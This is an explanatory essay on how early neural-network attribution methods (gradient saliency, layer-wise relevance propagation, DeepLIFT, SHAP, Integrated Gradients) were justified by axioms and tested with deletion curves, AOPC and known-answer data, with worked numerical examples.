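# How early attribution methods for neural networks were justified, and how they were later tested

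## What an attribution method claims and what would count as evidence for it

An attribution method scores each feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, for its contribution to a neural network's output on that input. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which brighter areas mark higher-scoring pixels. People want these scores because a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, and a doctor cannot learn by inspecting them why the network classified a scan as pneumonia.

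Many of the best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. Their inventors justified most of them with example pictures or mathematical axioms, and only a few tested whether the scores described the network. Most such tests came later, and researchers still disagree about which ones to trust.

### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue), and computes a score S_c for each class c. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities by the formula P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), so the probability of "husky" can rise merely because the score for "wolf" has fallen. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the scores rather than the probabilities to generate synthetic pictures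 typical of a class. They also used the scores for their gradient saliency map.

The gradient of a class score has one entry for every input number. Each entry is a partial derivative, the rate at which the score changes when that number alone increases slightly. Near a given image, the gradient w gives a linear approximation of the whole network, S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, and w can be computed in a single backward pass. To get one value per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues ignored the sign of the derivative and kept the largest of the three colour values. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. They added that one can expect such pixels to lie where the object is, but this is a separate claim about which parts of an image a classifier ought to use, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

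The gradient is one candidate for an attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of features, often a black image when the input is a photograph. This definition specifies the form of an attribution but not what "contribution" means, an ambiguity that a model with two features can illustrate.

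### Two right answers for a linear model

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. We will call x₁ the bond and x₂ the start-up. If the investor puts $100,000 into the bond and $1,000 into the start-up, the model predicts 105,000 + 10,000 = $115,000.

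Which investment matters more depends on the question. An investor with one more dollar to place should compare the weights, and the start-up's is almost ten times the bond's. An accountant who wants to know where the $115,000 came from should multiply each weight by its input, and then the bond's contribution is much larger. The rankings are opposite, but both are correct. The accountant's figures also assume a baseline of zero. If the investor would have bought the bond anyway, the sensible baseline is $100,000 in the bond and nothing in the start-up, and the bond's contribution becomes zero.

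| What someone wants to know | Calculation | Bond | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would one more dollar add? | weight | 1.05 | 10 |
| Where did the $115,000 come from? | weight × input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| What changed compared with holding only the bond? | weight × (input − baseline) | 0 | 10,000 |

Early papers took two different measures of importance from linear models. Simonyan and colleagues motivate their saliency map with a linear model in which the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the practice of debugging a linear model's predictions by multiplying its coefficients by the feature values.

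A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so one list of those weights describes the whole model. A deep network has no such fixed weight for each input feature. Its gradient at an image describes the network only near that image, and Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

The gradient can also be zero for a feature that clearly affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. That correctly describes the effect of a small change at x = 2, but it is a strange measure of how much x contributed to the output.

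Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and in this example it gives x the full credit of 1. But it can also give odd results. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the two features 10 and 6 at the input (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5). The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both inputs, but x₂ gets more credit at (1.5, 1.5) because two-thirds of the line from the baseline runs through the region where x₂ has the larger weight.

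Attribution methods that use the same baseline can still assign credit differently. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), its output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so x₁ gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. The output rises only when the last feature is switched, so each feature gets one half. A third procedure would set each feature back to zero separately and record how far the output falls, which gives each feature a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, conceded that choosing between their answer and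 the Shapley–Shubik answer is "somewhat subjective".

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle in a photograph remains recognisable when any one pixel is missing but becomes much harder to recognise when all the pixels of a wheel are missing. A single number per pixel cannot record both facts. The user's question may also be unclear. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". Fur might be a good answer to the first question but a useless answer to the second if it raises the scores for both breeds equally.

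Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each rests on different assumptions about absence, baseline and path. That seems right for min(x₁, x₂), where everyone can see the function and the disagreement is only about how to divide credit between the inputs. But once a researcher has said what a score means, the score can be false. For example, a procedure that returned the outline of the animal in an image whatever the network's weights were would not show what the network would do after a small change, or what any pixel contributed. In practice, researchers often don't say what their scores mean. *Feature salience* (2026) complains that many methods exist only as algorithms, built on informal intuitions that may be wrong, without a formal statement of the problem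 they solve.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard account of what a score should be faithful to comes from natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "reasoning process" has no agreed definition. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a narrower, more workable definition for saliency maps, which should mark all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

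The two properties differ when a classifier relies on the background. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained such a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

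Suppose this classifier labels a photo of a husky on snow as "wolf". A faithful map would highlight the snow, which would seem broken to someone who expects an animal classifier to use the animal's features. A map that highlighted the muzzle and ears would look much more sensible but would mislead the viewer into concluding that the classifier had confused two similar faces. The viewer might then collect more close-ups of faces, and the classifier would still label the next wolf on grass as a husky.

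Jacovi and Goldberg give a case with higher stakes. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They therefore argue that people should not grade explanations for faithfulness at all, because someone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it. Human-made answer keys fail for a related reason, because they record what a model should have used, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Ancona and colleagues had similarly argued that people who judge saliency maps by eye favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may describe the network better.

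Better performance by users does not show that an attribution method is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighted words look meaningful, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights would describe nothing about how the model reached its output.

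The argument against human grading is strong when nobody knows what the model does. It is weaker for the snow classifier, because its builders chose the training photographs and saw its answers on new ones, which gave them evidence that a map highlighting the snow was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against requiring perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two disagree. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

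### Where an odd map can come from

Suppose someone gets the snow classifier without its training photographs, runs an attribution method and sees the snow highlighted. The classifier may rely on the snow, or it may rely on the animal and the method may have put its scores in the wrong place, for instance because it gives high scores to sharp edges and there is a crisp shadow on the snow. The map can't show which is true, because both cases produce the same picture. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes how people get this wrong in practice: they blame the explanation when it accurately shows nonsensical relations that the network learned from flawed data.

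Next, the stranger paints the snow in the image dark grey, and the classifier's score for "wolf" drops. The snow may have mattered, or the score may have dropped only because a husky on a flat grey slab is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The test can also mislead in the other direction. If the stranger paints the snow plain white, the score may hardly move, because this classifier reacts to any light background at the bottom of the picture. The stranger would then wrongly conclude that the background was irrelevant.

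When a tester alters an image to check an attribution method, an odd result can come from the model, the method or the alteration. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they relied on axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that could tell these sources apart. This problem affects some tests less than others. If an experimenter has built the network by hand, they know what it computes, so the method is wrong if its map contradicts the design. Tests that scramble the network's weights leave the image unchanged, which rules out errors caused by altering it, such as by covering part of it with grey.

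Researchers have offered five kinds of evidence for attribution methods. The first, usual in the early papers, is example images, which readers use to judge whether the maps look plausible. The second is proof that a method satisfies axioms, which are general properties such as completeness, the requirement that the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The third comes from interventions, in which researchers change the input or the model and check whether the result fits the attribution, for example whether the class score falls when high-scoring pixels are removed. The fourth comes from tests with a known answer, in which researchers construct the images, and sometimes the network too, so that they know in advance which features the scores should pick out. The fifth comes from user studies, in which researchers measure whether people do a task, such as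 spotting a faulty classifier, better with the maps than without them.

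## 2015–2017: the first measurements, by deleting pixels

Researchers were testing attribution methods by intervention as early as 2015. They mainly used the deletion test, removing features in order of attribution, highest first, and measuring how fast the model's score fell. The score should fall quickly if the method has found the features the model relies on.

### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

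*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) includes an early version of this test. The paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The team tried the method on a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Nearly every pixel in these images is either black (coded as 1) or white (coded as −1), so the team could switch a pixel from one to the other by multiplying its value by −1.

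They flipped pixels in about a thousand images of the digit 3 and a thousand of the digit 4. The network's prediction for the correct digit fell sharply when they started with the highest-scoring pixels, and slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. Flipping any pixels damages an image, so the evidence is the difference between the two declines. They found the same difference when they averaged over all ten digits.

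Many of the high-scoring pixels were not part of the digit. The blank area to the left of a three gets a high score because ink there would make the three an eight. When the team flipped only high-scoring blank pixels, the threes turned into eights. They therefore refused to judge the scores by how well they matched the digit's outline. They also ran the test in reverse, computing scores for a wrong digit and flipping the pixels that counted against it. Partway through, the network classified the threes as eights, but the fours became "a noisy blob on top of a stick" instead of clear nines.

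Bach and colleagues called this analysis "semi-quantitative" and admitted that digits mildly favoured their method, because a person and a network probably recognise them by similar shapes. They also expected problems with photographs, where a pixel has no obvious opposite. For example, a grey box hides a flower well but hardly changes a grey road or a koala's fur.

### Region perturbation and the AOPC

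Later that year, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by using random noise. Their procedure, region perturbation, works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution on the original image, divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, and rank the squares from the highest score to the lowest.
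2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random value, run the classifier again, and record how far the class score has fallen.
3. Leave that noise in place, replace the next square, and record the total fall again. Continue until 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, are noise.
4. Average the recorded falls over all the steps, and then over all the images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

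AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

Here f is the class score, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. The AOPC is larger when the class score falls faster.

Suppose an image has ten regions and a class score of 10. Four of the regions contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the other six contribute nothing, and replacing a region only removes its contribution. Replacing the four highest-ranked regions then lowers the score to 0 if the ranking is perfect, and to 6 on average if it is random.

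| Regions replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score, perfect order | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 30/5 = 6 |
| Fall in score, random order (average) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10/5 = 2 |

The AOPC depends only on the order of the regions. A method that gave the four important regions scores of 100, 99, 98 and 97 would also get an AOPC of 6, although those scores are very inaccurate measures of how much each region contributed.

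AOPC also depends on the classifier and the photographs. As Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, its AOPC rose with its accuracy. Good rankings beat random ones by less in cluttered scenes, where there is evidence almost everywhere. An AOPC of 6 therefore means little by itself, and methods can be meaningfully compared only on the same classifier and images, with the same kind of replacement.

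### A comparison by the inventors of one of the methods

Samek and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation with the gradient and with deconvolution, an older method that sends the class score back through a reversed version of the network and discards negative signals. They used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. The scores came from two existing classifiers, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other on MIT Places. They repeated the noise step ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Running two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

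Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier having been trained on MIT Places, which made its gradients less reliable on SUN397 photographs because they lay outside its training data. This explanation raises a problem for their own test, because a photograph with about a sixth of its area replaced by noise is presumably even less like the training data than an unaltered SUN397 photograph.

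They also compared the sizes of the maps as PNG files, reasoning that a good map should be simple. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes, compared with 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for the gradient. This is a weak test because a blank map would produce a smaller file than any of them.

When the team later tried squares of other sizes, layer-wise relevance propagation still came first, but deconvolution beat the gradient only with squares of 9 × 9 pixels or larger.

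All five researchers who ran the comparison had also co-written the paper that introduced the winning method. But other researchers had supplied the classifiers, anyone could repeat the procedure, and the team kept the settings from their earlier paper instead of tuning them for the test. They argued that the test gave their method no built-in advantage, because region perturbation doesn't depend on the rule that scores must add up to the output.

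But the inventors of a method also have a say in what counts as success. Samek and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient addresses the slightly different problem of how the score responds to small changes. Their test overwrites whole squares with noise. In the investment example, this is like asking where the $115,000 came from and marking down an answer that gives how much one more dollar would add. The result is good evidence that layer-wise relevance propagation ranked regions better for this kind of damage on these two classifiers, but it doesn't show that the gradient failed to measure what it is defined to measure.

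### Agreement with human labels

Other measures compare the map with a human label and do not use the model. One is the share of the attribution that falls inside a bounding box, a rectangle that a person has drawn around the object. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel lies on the labelled object. These measures are easy to apply because many photograph collections already include boxes, but they test whether the map looks plausible to a person. A procedure that always pointed to the middle of the picture would score well on photographs of centred objects, whatever the classifier did.

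Sundararajan and colleagues objected to the bounding-box measure because an object's surroundings can contribute to a prediction. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for instance, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used the same boxes instead to measure how much a classifier relied on context. They divided the average score of the pixels outside the box by the average score of those inside, with a high ratio suggesting reliance on context. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind that summarises the local patterns in an image statistically. In photographs of boats, the deep network's maps highlighted the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the water below it. The two classifiers had fairly similar average precision on boats, at 77% and 71%.

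If those maps were faithful, a bounding-box test would have given the attribution method a low score for exposing a weakness in the classifier. But a high ratio can be treated as a fact about the classifier only by assuming that the method is faithful. The team first checked their maps for the Fisher vector classifier by region perturbation, but compared them only with perturbing regions in a random order.

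### Single pixels and groups of pixels

Even within one deletion test, which method does better can depend on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which sets each pixel to zero separately and records the fall in the score, on an image of a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 removals Integrated Gradients was ahead. They explained that the blank pixels in the middle of the zero may matter little individually but a lot together.

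An insertion curve reverses the deletion test. The tester starts with a blank or blurred image, adds the highest-ranked pixels first, and measures how fast the classifier's score rises. This shows which features are enough to produce the score, whereas deletion shows which features are necessary for it. Suppose either the face or the tail of a husky is enough for the full score. Deleting only the face doesn't lower the score, because the tail is still there, but adding the face to a blank image restores the full score.

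Ancona and colleagues proposed a measure that also checks the sizes of the attributions. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the attributions of those features add up to the change in the output when all of them are set to zero:

Σᵢ∈S aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to 0), for every set S of n features

When n is the total number of features, this property is completeness with a baseline of zero. Occlusion satisfies the property by construction when n is 1.

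The function min(x₁, x₂) shows why a method can't satisfy sensitivity-n for every n. At the input (1, 3) the output is 1. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-1 requires each feature to have a score of 1. Setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1. No pair of scores meets both conditions. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-n for all n only when the model behaves linearly.

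They therefore measured how close each method came. For each input and each value of n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per data set. The models included digit classifiers, image classifiers and two networks that classified film reviews.

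The correlation for occlusion was best for small sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and related methods did better on larger sets. All the methods did equally well on a shallow network for film reviews, which behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. The experiment is more informative than a single ranking because it shows which set sizes each method handles well. It still relies on altered images, some of them with most of their pixels set to zero.

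### The altered image may simply be strange

By November 2016, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had published the main objection to the deletion test, which is that the score might drop simply because the altered images are out of distribution. They raised it in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, where they used the test on an early form of Integrated Gradients. In each of 150 images, they removed the 5,000 pixels that the method ranked highest, a tenth of the image, in 50 steps. The score fell further than when they removed the pixels that the plain gradient ranked highest, so the testers' own method had again done better. But they warned that the altered images were often unnatural, and they repeated the objection in 2017.

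Suppose that in the image with ten regions, each patch of noise lowers the score by an extra half point, wherever it is, because it makes the picture look strange. The AOPC rises from 6 to 7 for the perfect order and from 2 to 3 for the random order, so the gap between them is still 4. Comparing each method with a random order, as Samek and colleagues did, cancels out damage that is the same for every region.

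It doesn't cancel damage that depends on where the noise goes. Noise creates new sharp edges in a smooth sky, while the same noise might have little effect in gravel. A method that favoured smooth areas could therefore get a high AOPC without finding anything the classifier had used in the original photograph.

The objection that a score may fall because the altered image is strange is weaker when the score doesn't fall. In one photograph in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a network recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but the gradient mostly highlighted pixels to the left of the camera and above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997. This is fairly good evidence that the network didn't need those areas to recognise the camera.

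By 2017, Samek's team was defending the unnatural images as a deliberate choice. They argued that uniform noise treats all regions equally, whereas a model that generates realistic replacements would add its own biases. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to find regions whose destruction would harm the prediction, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about what produced the score on the original photograph.

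The deletion test had not become a common standard by the end of 2017. Ancona and colleagues wrote in November 2017 that the field had no common benchmark and that researchers often still judged maps by eye. Researchers later tried to fix the test by retraining the model on the altered images or by filling the deleted areas with more realistic content.

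## 2015–2017: attribution methods justified by axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would show whether a wrong-looking result came from the altered image, the model or the attribution method. An axiom rules out the first two causes because it can be checked without an image or a trained network. For example, an axiom might require that a method never give credit to a feature that the function ignores. If a method breaks this rule on a formula with two inputs, the error must come from the method.

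Other researchers had already used general properties to justify their methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (2015) and DeepLIFT (2016) are each based on a rule about what the scores must add up to, and SHAP (2017) came with a proof that only one method satisfies a particular set of properties.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and conservation

Bach and colleagues call each pixel's share of the class score f(x) its relevance, which is positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. As their method passes relevance back from the output, the total must stay the same in every layer, a requirement they call conservation:

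f(x) = Σ R (last layer) = … = Σ R (pixels)

Each neuron shares its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j, it supplies zᵢⱼ = xᵢ·wᵢⱼ and gets back

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is everything neuron j received. For example, a neuron with relevance 12 that received 6 from one neuron and 2 from another returns 9 to the first and 3 to the second. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives the reason for using xᵢ·wᵢⱼ instead of the weight alone: intuitively, a feature is relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is also present.

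In practice the totals are only approximately equal. Most neurons have a bias, a constant added regardless of the input. With a bias of 2, the neuron in the example returns 7.2 and 2.4, and the remaining 2.4 stays with the bias. The rule also becomes unstable when the inputs nearly cancel. If the neuron received 6 and −5.9, it would return 720 and −708. Bach and colleagues therefore offered a version with a small constant in the denominator, which keeps the numbers bounded but loses some more relevance.

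They conceded that conservation by itself neither picks out one answer nor guarantees a meaningful one. Suppose a neuron has relevance 4 and received 6 from neuron A and −2 from neuron B. All of these ways of sharing conserve the total:

| How the neuron shares its relevance of 4 | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to what each supplied | 6 | −2 |
| Positive and negative inputs separately, weighted 2 and −1 | 8 | −4 |
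| Positive and negative inputs separately, weighted ½ and ½ | 2 | 2 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 3 | 1 |

The last row is Bach and colleagues' own counterexample. They considered it unrealistic because it counts every feature as evidence for the classifier's prediction, even though B lowered the score. The two middle rows use a variant that they recommended as another way to address instability, in which the two weights must add up to 1. With equal weights, it also gives B positive relevance here. They presented layer-wise relevance propagation as a set of constraints that several different algorithms could meet, so the evidence for any one rule had to come from elsewhere, such as their pixel-flipping tests.

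### Gradient times input

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied each input value by its gradient. The product estimates how much the output would drop if that input were zero and the network behaved like its linear approximation. Their evidence that this improved on the plain gradient was example images.

They also proved that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores, provided that the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and that the denominators include the biases but no stabilising constant. The relevance that passes from neuron k to neuron i through neuron j is

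(xᵢwᵢⱼ / xⱼ) · (xⱼwⱼₖ / xₖ) · Rₖ

The two xⱼ factors cancel. If k is the output neuron, its relevance Rₖ equals its activation xₖ, so Rₖ and xₖ cancel too. This leaves xᵢ·wᵢⱼ·wⱼₖ, and summing over every neuron j gives xᵢ times the gradient. An inactive ReLU passes nothing back under either method.

So the basic form of a method that its inventors had justified by conservation turned out to be the gradient with an extra multiplication. It therefore shares the gradient's main weakness of giving a feature no credit wherever the output has become flat.

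### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, replaces gradients with differences. The user picks a reference input, such as a black image for digits on a black background, and runs the network on both the reference and the actual input. Every neuron then has a difference from its reference activation, Δ. The contributions C of a set of inputs to a neuron t must add up to that neuron's difference:

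Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

In DeepLIFT, the contributions to a neuron's output add up to the difference between that output and its value on a reference input. This property is called summation-to-delta, and for the network as a whole it is the same as completeness with the reference as the baseline. For a neuron with a single input, DeepLIFT divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input. It then multiplies these ratios back through the network, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives.

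The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, shows the benefit. As x goes from a reference of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and its output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio of output change to input change is ½ for the ReLU, and also ½ for the whole function because the two minus signs in the formula cancel. Multiplying this ratio by the change of 2 in x gives a contribution of 1, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

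Scoring inputs by differences from a reference also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output is 0 and gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient times input gives x a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1.

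The 2017 paper added a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases where positive and negative inputs to a neuron cancel out. It measures the effect of the positive inputs with and without the negative inputs, averages the two results, and does the same for the negative inputs.

Shrikumar and colleagues also tested their scores, which makes DeepLIFT a partial exception among methods built on axioms. They erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, from handwritten digits to turn one digit into another, choosing pixels that a method scored higher for the original digit than for the target. Erasing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the classifier's odds towards the new digit the most. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and they took this as a sign that flat regions were not much of a problem for this network.

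They also tested the methods on artificial data, for which the right answer was known. They inserted zero to three copies of the short patterns to which two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind into random DNA sequences of 200 letters. One network learned three tasks: detecting whether both patterns were present, whether GATA1's was, and whether TAL1's was. A good method should give TAL1's pattern a high score on the first and third tasks and a low one on the second. Multiplying the input by guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that drops negative signals on the way back, gave TAL1's pattern positive scores on the GATA1 task. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's original rule occasionally missed TAL1's pattern on the task that required both. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

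This avoids the problem of strange altered images, since the experimenters never altered a sequence after training. But it relies on the network having learned the task as intended, because the experimenters knew what determined the labels and inferred from that what the network used.

### SHAP: Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their answer from game theory. The Shapley value is a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are features, and the payoff f(S) is the output that the model would be expected to give if only the features in the set S were known. With M features, the score of feature i is

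φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i added) − f(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the change in the payoff when i is added, averaged over every order, as in the Shapley–Shubik method.

One of the paper's examples is a sickness score that equals 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either fever or a cough, and 2 with both. For a patient with both, adding fever first raises the score by 5, and then adding the cough lowers it by 3. In the other order, the cough raises it by 5 and fever lowers it by 3. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom is assigned 1, and these values add up to the patient's score of 2.

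Lundberg and Lee considered methods that explain an output as a base value plus one score for each feature that is present. They asked for these properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

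*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Lundberg and Lee, defines a class of additive feature attribution methods. The class includes DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Lundberg and Lee adapted a theorem that Young published in 1985 to prove that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They concluded that any method in the class that departs from Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. They had already argued in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) that Shapley values could unify such methods.

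The theorem takes the payoffs f(S) as given, but an image classifier can't run on half of an image, so its output for a subset of features has to be defined. SHAP defines f(S) as the average output over inputs that share the known features. This is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated it by assuming that the features are independent. Their fastest approximation also assumes that the model is linear and replaces each missing feature with its average value. These choices can give different payoffs, and the Shapley values are unique only once the payoffs are fixed.

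To calculate Shapley values, "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (2017) gives weights that make LIME's linear regression return them. LIME had originally used weights chosen by rule of thumb. Under the new weighting, a set of s features out of M gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of ¼ and sets of two get ⅛.

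Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to divide the credit in simple cases. Thirty people judged the sickness score. Fifty-two judged a story about three men who got 5, 4 and 0 questions right and together won $5, a dollar for each question the best of them got right. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men share the first four dollars equally and the first man alone earns the fifth. DeepLIFT's original rule for a maximum gives the first man all $5. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods.

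The usual objection to human grading is weaker here because the participants knew the whole rule that produced the output. But the study measured whether people find Shapley values a natural way to share credit, which nobody could judge for a network with thousands of input pixels. Lundberg and Lee also repeated the digit test from the DeepLIFT paper on 20 random images, and methods closer to Shapley values did better.

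### Integrated Gradients: two requirements

The gradient's weakness in flat regions affects real networks as well as small formulas. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues took 30 random ImageNet photographs and gradually brightened each one from black to normal. The top class's score levelled off for every image, and for most it did so by a fifth of full brightness. Scores before the softmax and activations inside the network also levelled off. The gradient at full brightness therefore describes the network's behaviour after most of the change has happened.

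Their first axiom, Sensitivity, covers this case. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where it gives x a score of zero at x = 2. Guided backpropagation violates it on another network, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal sent back towards x₂ is always negative, so guided backpropagation drops it and gives x₂ a score of zero for every input.

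The second axiom is Implementation Invariance, which requires a method to give identical scores for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Their example compares that small network with a differently built one that computes exactly the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both outputs are 1, and the scores for x₁ and x₂ work out as follows:

| Method | ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) |
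|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, original rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, biases left out of the denominators | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, biases included | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

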